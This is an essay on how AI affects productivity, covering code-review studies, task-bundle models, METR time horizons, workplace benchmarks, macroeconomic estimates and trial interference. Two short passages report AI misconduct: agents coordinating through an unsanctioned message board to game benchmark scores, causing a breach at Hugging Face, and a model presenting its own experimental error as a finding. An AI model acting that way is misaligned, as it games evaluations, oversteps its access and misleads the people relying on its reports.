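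Developers who have to double a metric may do so without producing more, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company kept up by letting more of its code skip careful human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Careful human review did not get faster.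 In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received it took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging, compared with 63 hours before the surge.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) did not rise. Much of the human review may never have caught serious problems, in which case the company lost little by dropping it. Or the harm may not have appeared yet. Reverts show only the mistakes that someone notices and chooses to undo, and they miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to change in three years. He et al. conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage.

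This company was close to a best case, with no limit on its AI budget and plenty of new code. In projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44%. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The study also didn't follow the work past pull requests, so it can't show whether the company released better products or sold more of them. In the GitHub data, the combined gain from autocomplete and interactive agents was about 76% for pull requests but about 30% for releases.

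### How long bottlenecks last

If AI spreads to the steps that now hold a process back, the gains could grow quickly. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup of half the work multiplies output by 1.8. Making that half infinitely fast would raise the multiple only to 2, but extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3. A forecaster who sees little effect from today's tools and assumes the bottlenecks will stay where they are could badly underestimate the effect of the next generation.

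AI appears to be moving into later steps already. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, whereas autonomous agents submit whole pull requests, and AI now reviews most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied. AI review has removed the review bottleneck only if it catches what a careful colleague would have caught. Otherwise, the company has just shifted the work to whoever has to fix the code later.

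Firms can also reorganize around a bottleneck. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make development teams smaller and put more people on the late stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Since jobs are bundles of tasks, this would change what many developers do. Demirer and his colleagues cite as a precedent the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked and taught people new skills.

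But clearing one bottleneck often exposes another. A team that automates its reviews may then be unable to test its products fast enough, and a team that automates testing may run out of customers. Evidence from the app stores suggests that some software makers are already limited by a lack of customers, which coding tools can't fix.

History suggests that bottlenecks do give way, though slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) in the US private sector would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. By this estimate, most of the growth came from automating new tasks. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks businesses automated and when. It also covers seven decades in which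 most machines did only one kind of job. AI systems that can write, test and review code may move from one bottleneck to the next much faster.

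## From tasks to jobs and firms

In software, faster coding led to a much smaller increase in finished products. A similar problem arises with jobs, where people often assume that if AI can do the tasks in a job, it can do the job, and that a firm can therefore produce as much with fewer employees. Both inferences can be wrong, and sometimes they understate AI's effect.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

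Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. To estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI, researchers list its tasks, judge which ones AI can do and calculate their share of the job. If AI can do four of an accountant's ten equally long tasks, the job is 40% exposed. This figure leaves out any change in the other six tasks, although the accountant now has more time for them.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study this effect in *O-Ring Automation*. Like Kremer, they assume that the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the remaining ones and do them better.

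Suppose an analyst has six hours to collect data, analyze it and write a report. Each hour spent on a task adds 0.25 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1, and the report's value is the product of the three qualities. With two hours per task, each has a quality of 0.5, and the report is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If AI takes over one of the three tasks, data collection, and does it with the same quality of 0.5, the analyst can spend three hours on each of the other two. Their quality rises to 0.75, and the report is worth 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28, so the analyst produces more than twice as much value in the same six hours.

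If AI also took over the analysis at a quality of 0.5, the value would fall to 0.25, because the analyst can't raise the quality of the writing above 1. So automating one task can be worthwhile when automating the next is not, even if AI is equally good at both. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, adding up the exposed ones overstates how many workers AI will displace. Workers' pay can rise while they still do some of the job.

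But the job can also disappear suddenly. If AI could do all three tasks at a quality of 0.9, a report made without the analyst would be worth 0.73, compared with 0.81 if the analyst did one of the tasks. Many employers wouldn't pay a salary for that difference. A forecast that extrapolated from the period when AI made analysts more valuable would be badly wrong.

Firms can also change which tasks belong to a job. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish jobs whose tasks a firm can easily separate (weak bundles) from jobs whose tasks it can't (strong bundles). For example, a translation agency can have AI write first drafts and pay people only to correct them. It is harder to split the job of a lawyer who drafts a contract and then negotiates it, because the negotiator needs to know why each clause is there. AI is more likely to replace part of the translator's job and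 to assist with the whole of the lawyer's.

An AI may be unable to do some tasks at all. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, but points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

### Technical and organizational difficulty

Even a complete list of tasks can leave out the work of fitting them together. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the service dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and there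 is a deadline.

Barres and colleagues define organizational task difficulty as the difficulty of having to get information, decisions or permission from other people. Technical task difficulty is what remains once someone has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organizationally easy. Giving a routine dose of medicine is technically easy for a nurse but organizationally hard, because a physician must first order it and a pharmacist must check it.

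To see how often AI tests include organizational difficulty, the researchers checked 522 prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) for six features, such as tasks that depend on other people's work, information spread across several sources, and limits on who may decide. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) were described as including any of the six, and about half of those were described as including just one. Only four benchmarks required the AI to use knowledge held by colleagues.

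Two of the four authors, including the first, work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in evaluation and could benefit if AI developers decide they need a new kind of test. For the count, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the benchmarks from their papers. It had to support every positive label with a quotation, but it could miss features that a paper doesn't describe. The share of prominent benchmarks that claim at least one organizational feature is rising, from one of the 49 published before 2023 to 33% of those from 2026.

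The lack of tests doesn't mean that AI is bad at organizational work, and the existing evidence is mixed. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Barres helped to create, agents succeed much less often when they have to guide a user than when they act alone. But Barres and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 AI agents organized themselves through an unsanctioned message board to game their scores, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems.

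### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time.

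METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

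An AI with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a day's work, partly because it fails half of the eight-hour tasks. Horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. If a working day consists of eight one-hour tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the AI completes all eight only 17% of the time.

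The human times also need care, because METR mostly timed people who were new to the code they had to work on. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that when METR compared times on problems from its own software, the people who maintained that software solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to set the human times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an employee who knew the code could finish an "eight-hour" task in about half an hour to an hour and a half.

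Witkin also quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A computer could score every task, the AI didn't have to deal with other agents, and a single mistake rarely had serious consequences. Resources were rarely limited, and the environment changed little unless the AI changed it. The conditions these tasks lacked are similar to the organizational conditions that Barres and colleagues find missing from most benchmarks.

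The November update includes more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Witkin thinks these problems, together with small samples and the hourly pay that METR gave its human participants, make the graph nearly worthless, which seems too strong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide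 them by 2.3. The trend could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

Doublings may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

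Time horizons can also understate what AI can do. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a blog post by a METR employee, reports that of METR's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which could take people weeks or months. A firm with many long but well-specified tasks might therefore get more from AI than the horizon suggests.

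In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents in its own research completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models). An agent can evidently manage some tasks that would take a person days, yet fail to complete most tasks of a few hours without help.

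Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, models' horizons are 33 times as long on METR's tasks as on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on another index. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own experts need, while METR uses newcomers, the 5-to-18-fold difference in speed between the two groups could also explain much of the gap.

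### Tests based on real work

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animation, architecture and game design. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Models have improved a lot since, so neither score describes today's AI. But at the time, someone who had seen only one of the two tests would have had a very different idea of how close AI was to replacing professionals, depending on which one they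 had seen.

The tests differ in their tasks and standards. GDPval consists largely of documents and similar files, which suit language models, while many of the freelance projects need specialized design software and take longer. An AI can do well on GDPval by matching one professional's attempt, even if a client would have sent both back. Neither test measures a whole job. Barres and colleagues found no organizational features in either, because the AI works alone and gets the relevant materials at the start.

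The research group Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real job by testing AI on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

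Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague unaware of the mistake could have wasted days on it, even if the rest of the report was excellent.

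*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a November round, none of six models met the standard on any task, as had happened before. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A manager who used only the index to choose between them would have missed this large difference.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch runs the test. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and partly automated it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, models will always seem to fail at everything left. The test is also small, covers only one organization's work, and is graded by hand.

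Still, the chart task suggests that AI's effects on a firm might come suddenly. While a person still has to find and fix AI's mistakes, raising its score from 65% to 82% may save only some checking time. Once AI meets the standard, the firm can hand over the whole task. Handing over several tasks in a short time could change the firm much more than years of rising scores did.

### What has happened inside firms

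Official records of pay and hours allow a more direct check. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to these records. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

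This evidence is about chatbots and dates from before coding agents became common. Pay and hours are also poor measures of output. If workers used AI to write better reports in the same hours for the same salary, their employers might have gained without any change in these records. Averages could also hide changes in hiring for some groups, such as young workers.

Executives are better placed to see what happens to the firm as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the US around the end of 2025. In an earlier version of the study, executives thought AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the effects on revenue and employment implied a gain of only about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.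 In a separate international survey, managers also reported small changes so far and expected moderate ones.

Researchers calculated the lower figures from what the same executives believed AI had done to their revenue and headcount, so they are not an independent measurement of AI's effect. The survey also offered broad ranges as answers, which could matter when effects are this small. An executive who thought AI had raised revenue by half a percent would probably have chosen "little to no change".

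Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two figures probably comes from delayed revenue and quality improvements that haven't yet raised sales. Executives may also overestimate AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Firms showed little sign of replacing many employees. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles, and executives expected it to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Large firms expected cuts, while small ones expected to grow slightly. The productivity gains were most closely linked to better products and reaching more customers. Cutting labor costs had no consistent link to the gains, though it mattered somewhat more at large firms. A forecast based only on which tasks AI can take over would miss gains from new products.

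### Delayed or absent?

The strongest reason to expect larger effects later is that most firms had barely started. More than 40% of the companies invested nothing in AI in 2025. Among firms with fewer than 500 employees, median planned spending for 2026 was $12,500, mostly for items such as subscriptions and training. A company that has only bought chatbot accounts has not yet tested the effect of redesigning its jobs around AI, and firms had to make that kind of change to benefit from computers.

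But any disappointing result can be explained away by saying "it takes time" unless someone specifies how much time. Baslandze and colleagues report revenue and employment expectations from executives that imply a testable forecast: AI will raise productivity in 2026 by 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones. Executives in this survey have predicted their own firms' sales well, though that doesn't mean they can predict the effects of a new technology. If the 2026 gains are well below these figures, even at firms that invested early and reorganized their work, delay will become a less convincing explanation.

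## From task savings to national productivity

Executives can report what AI has done inside their own firms, but governments and investors also want to know its effect on the whole economy, often years in advance. Economists can estimate this by adding up savings on tasks. Two well-known estimates for the US use the same theorem to do so, but one is about 17 times the other.

### Hulten's theorem

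In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to calculate what an improvement in one part of an economy adds to the whole. Applied to tasks, the rule is to multiply each task's share of the economy by the proportion by which its cost falls, then add up the results:

gain in productivity ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about s × c, where s is the task's share of all costs in the economy and c is its fractional cost saving. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

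The formula doesn't include the elasticity of substitution, which mattered a lot for teams of programmers. In an efficient economy, the last dollar spent on bookkeeping is worth as much as the last dollar spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars from one use to another gains almost nothing. In the bookkeeping example, the exact gain is 0.20% if the elasticity is 0 and 0.22% if it is 2.

The theorem relies on three assumptions to get from task savings to national productivity. The first is that markets are efficient. If a monopoly keeps too few people working in an industry, a technology that draws workers into that industry will add more to national productivity than the formula implies. The second is that the set of tasks stays the same, so the formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. The third is that the changes are small, because a large change alters the shares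 used in the formula.

The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to larger changes in 2019 by adding a second term. If a task with share s becomes g times faster, the logarithm of the gain is roughly

s ln g + ½ s′ (ln g)²

where s′ is the rate at which the task's share changes as ln g rises. When the elasticity is below 1, a task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, so s′ is negative and the gain is smaller than Hulten's theorem implies. Bad shocks do more harm than it implies, for the same reason. Much cheaper electricity would help most businesses a little, but losing most of the supply would stop nearly all of them.

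AI speeds up some tasks enough for the elasticity to matter. If 11% of all work became five times faster, output would rise by about 19% at an elasticity of 1, but by only 12% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

### Two estimates from one theorem

The smaller estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It starts from earlier research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. Acemoglu assumes that only 23% of this work would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, not language models.

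For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averages two early experiments. In one, AI cut the time professionals spent on writing by 40%, and in the other, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. The average is 27%. Since wages make up only about 53% of the cost of these tasks, the calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53%, because both experiments used tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn, and savings on harder tasks will probably be smaller.

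Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory published the larger estimate at Anthropic in November 2025. They had Claude examine 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with Claude and how long it would have taken a professional without AI. On average the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as having no gain. By METR's reckoning, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving means doing them five times faster. The gain is therefore

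0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

which METR describes as around 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assume that it takes ten years for everyone to adopt AI, so the gain comes to 1.8% a year. This is for labor productivity, or output per hour worked. To get TFP they multiply by labor's share of income, 0.64, which gives about 1.1% a year.

They use the logarithm of the speedup where Acemoglu uses the percentage saved. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using the logarithm means assuming that demand for a task rises by 1% whenever the time it takes falls by 1%, so people would spend the same total time on the task however fast it became.

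| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Saving per task, as entered in the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 | 6.0 |
| Labor's share | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% | about 17 |

Most of the gap comes from the saving per task. Anthropic's time saving is three times as large as Acemoglu's 27%, and using the logarithm on a saving that large doubles its effect on the estimate. At 27% the choice of formula hardly matters, since using the logarithm would have raised Acemoglu's estimate only from 0.66% to 0.77%.

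*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) also traces the disagreement to the saving per task, but gives different inputs. In its comparison, both estimates cover 18% to 20% of wages, and Claude makes tasks 9 to 12 times faster. These numbers would give a gain of 40% to 50% over ten years in Anthropic's formula, so METR's inputs fit the published result much better.

Adhikari suggests several reasons why the savings differ so much. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose the tasks. Claude is also judging its own usefulness. But AI improved between the 2022–2023 experiments and the late-2025 conversations, so some of the difference is probably real. Acemoglu's 27% is likely too low for current models, even if Anthropic's 80% was too high for the models of its time.

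### What the fivefold speedup applies to

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks. Using the tasks' titles and descriptions, Claude ranked them by length almost as accurately as the developers' own forecasts did (the correlation with actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers). The test covered only software and didn't measure how well Claude estimates the time people take with AI.

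A larger problem is that Claude has no information about what happens after a conversation ends, when the user may have to check and correct the answer. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites a study by the business software company Workday, which found that this kind of work uses up 37% to 40% of the time AI appears to save. Suppose AI cuts an hour's task to 12 minutes, but the user spends 40% of the 48 minutes saved on checking. The task then takes about 31 minutes, so the speedup is a little under twofold instead of fivefold. If every task had that speedup, Anthropic's estimate would fall from 1.8% to about 0.7% a year.

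METR's main objection is that the calculation takes the fivefold speedup on the requests people chose to make and applies it to everything in the same O*NET category. This objection would apply even if Claude had timed every conversation perfectly. One category covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Writing a memo from supplied material may well take a fifth of the usual time, but this doesn't mean that every document in the category would.

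For example, before AI, an office worker might have spent two hours a week on routine memos, which AI makes five times faster, and eight hours on other such documents, which AI can't help with. AI would cut the total from ten hours to 8.4. But the worker only asks Claude for routine memos, so the transcripts contain only fivefold speedups. If every category were like this one, the gain for the economy over ten years would be 0.11 × 0.2 × ln 5, or about 3.5%.

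The worker may also start writing more routine memos because they have become quick to write. Total time on documents could then stay at ten hours, and the records would not show that the mix had changed. METR points out that if people switch enough within a category, a huge speedup on the tasks researchers observe is compatible with a tiny gain in value. An estimate that weights tasks by how people worked before AI would normally be too low, as uplift on old tasks is, but METR thinks this one is probably too high.

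The objection is persuasive about the direction of the error but doesn't establish its size. To measure it, researchers would need to time a random sample of the tasks people did before they had AI, including those nobody would think of giving to a chatbot.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues revised the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026. According to Adhikari, allowing for bottlenecks and for tasks on which Claude fails reduced it from 1.8 to between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points a year. This is still about 7 to 12 times Acemoglu's figure when both are expressed as TFP. The researchers left out tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times, and Adhikari reports that including them would have raised the estimate to around 5 points a year. They tried different elasticities of substitution, but METR notes that they still assumed the same speedup for everything in an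 O*NET category.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Both of Anthropic's estimates assume that AI will stay for ten years as good as it was in late 2025, and it has already improved a great deal. They also leave out any effect of AI on scientific research. Tamkin and McCrory present their figure as an exercise based on how people were using Claude at the time, and don't claim that it is the most likely future.

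Economists can also estimate AI's effect on productivity by comparing it with earlier technologies. Hazan reports that the economist Philippe Aghion expects AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, similar to the boosts from information technology (0.8) and electricity (1.3). This comparison avoids the problem of adding up tasks, but it depends on AI resembling those technologies.

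### What the national figures show

US labor productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (November 2026). This means that productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months and would rise by 3.6% if it kept that pace for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, also from November, gives the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

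The 3.6% figure could be cited as evidence of an AI effect, because it is exactly the sum of Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8% and the 1.8% average annual growth it gave for the period since 2019. But the 2.1% figure equals the average since 1947, which would suggest that nothing unusual is happening.

Quarterly productivity growth is too erratic to decide between these stories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts annualized growth at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025. Two quarters later it was 0.3%, revised down from 0.8%, according to Quartz (2026). Swings this large would hide an effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1% a year. The effect Anthropic estimates would eventually be visible, but its estimate is a ten-year average, and we can't infer the gain in 2026 from it because adoption may start slowly and speed up later.

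### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

Technologies have spread before without any obvious effect on productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle that became known as Solow's paradox. The effect appeared later, when US productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, according to Hazan. Electricity took longer. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the gains did not show up in national figures until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had been built upward around a central drive shaft, and owners had to redesign them to make full use of the new motors.

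Part of the explanation is that many people use AI only a little. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas reviews an international survey of nearly 6,000 executives. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% had noticed no effect on productivity or employment over three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, the gain would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

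In a 2024 survey of US workers, AI users estimated that it saved them 5% to 6% of their hours. Only 23% of working-age people had used AI for work in the previous week, so the average saving across all workers was smaller, at about 1.4%. The researchers note that people may have taken some of the saved time as leisure.

Productivity statistics can also miss investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity falls at first and then rises above where it started. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and the other 95 produce 5% less than the full staff did. The redesign is an investment, just as a new warehouse would be, but official figures mostly don't count it as output. They do count the hours of all 100 employees, so measured productivity drops by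 5%.

Once the redesign is finished, the five employees go back to their old work and everyone benefits from the new system. Measured productivity then rises too much, because the statistics never recorded the investment behind the improvement. The missing amounts can be large. Imas reports that when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for unmeasured investment related to software and computer hardware, TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figures.

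The J-curve can explain weak results only at firms that are making this kind of investment, so it does little to explain results at the many companies in the survey by Baslandze and her colleagues that had invested nothing in AI. A dip also doesn't guarantee a lasting rise. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whom Hazan cites, points out that the productivity surge from computers and the internet lasted barely a decade and was mostly confined to the US.

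Some benefits don't appear in productivity figures because nobody pays for them. Imas describes a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. They estimate that the value readers get from books beyond the price they pay could still rise by 25% to 50%. GDP leaves this gain out, so productivity figures do too.

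### Reading AI into strong growth

Good productivity figures are just as easy to misread. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a 4.9% annualized rise in US productivity, the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, to heavy business investment in AI. But productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year before. The Productivity Institute breaks the quarterly rise into 5.4% growth in output and 0.5% growth in hours worked, neither of which shows whether AI contributed.

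Average productivity can rise even when no worker gets faster. If a chip factory produces more per hour than a restaurant, moving jobs from restaurants to chip factories raises the national average. A boom in building data centers could cause such a shift whether or not the AI inside them helped anyone work. Inferring from the average that individual workers have become more productive would be a fallacy of division.

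Revisions can also make productivity growth appear to accelerate. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with fourth-quarter growth, this raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. If the new figures are right, Americans produced more per hour than economists had thought, but the revision doesn't show why.

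Some economists do see AI in these figures. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the take-off from AI was finally visible. According to Imas, Jason Furman, who had been skeptical, came to agree that AI may be contributing. Furman relied partly on studies of businesses, which makes his argument stronger than one based on the totals alone. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, by contrast, had projected that AI would add only about 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025.

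The timing of recent productivity growth doesn't settle whether AI caused it. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before most companies had tried generative AI. A calculation that Hazan cites attributes half of US labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI, but that category includes all kinds of software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT.

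Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't is more informative than looking at one national total. Imas summarizes a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, which estimated that adopting AI raised a firm's labor productivity by 4% on average. Firms that adopt AI may already be better run, so the researchers used adoption by comparable US firms to help separate the effect of AI from the quality of the firm. Even if the 4% is correct, economists can't multiply it by the share of firms that use AI to get a national gain, because some of the adopters' extra sales may have come from competitors, whose productivity would then have fallen.

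## Effects that change when everyone uses the tool

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can overstate the gain from universal adoption, because adopters may take sales from the others. The same problem can arise in a trial with individuals, even if researchers assign AI at random and measure everything accurately.

### How interference changes a result

A simple trial assumes that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This assumption, called no interference, is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). No interference is a reasonable assumption for blood-pressure pills, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another's blood pressure, but it fails when people compete for something scarce, such as jobs.

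Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Researchers give a random half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Of the 500 people with the tool, 60 find a job (12%), and of the 500 without it, 40 do (8%). The trial shows a gain of 4 percentage points. But if all 1,000 get the tool, there are still only 100 jobs, so the success rate stays at 10%.

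The trial correctly measured the advantage of having the tool when half of one's rivals lack it. That advantage has two equal parts, because the tool raised its users' chances from 10% to 12% and lowered everyone else's from 10% to 8%. To write this as a formula, let Y(z, p) be the success rate when a share p of applicants has the tool, where z is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't:

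effect in the trial = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

effect of full adoption = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Without interference, p makes no difference and the two effects are equal. In the example, the first effect is 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points and the second is 10% − 10% = 0.

The figures in the example would result if the tool made each application 1.5 times as likely to win as one written without it. The table shows the results at other levels of adoption.

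| Share of applicants with AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI | Gain a trial would show | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points | 10% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 4.4 points | 10% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 points | 10% |
| 75% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 3.6 points | 10% |
| Almost all | 10.0% | 6.7% | 3.3 points | 10% |

A trial would show a gain at every level of adoption, although the total never changes. Once almost everyone has the tool, users do no better than they did before it existed, but anyone who gives it up falls to 6.7%. People might therefore keep paying for a tool that leaves them no better off as a group.

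Interference can also make a trial's result too small. Suppose half the programmers in an office get an AI that saves each of them an hour a week and also writes clear notes on their code. The notes save every programmer in the office two hours a week. A trial would show a gain of only one hour, because both groups benefit from the notes. If everyone had the AI, there would be twice as many notes, and each programmer could save as much as five hours a week.

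### Job counseling in France

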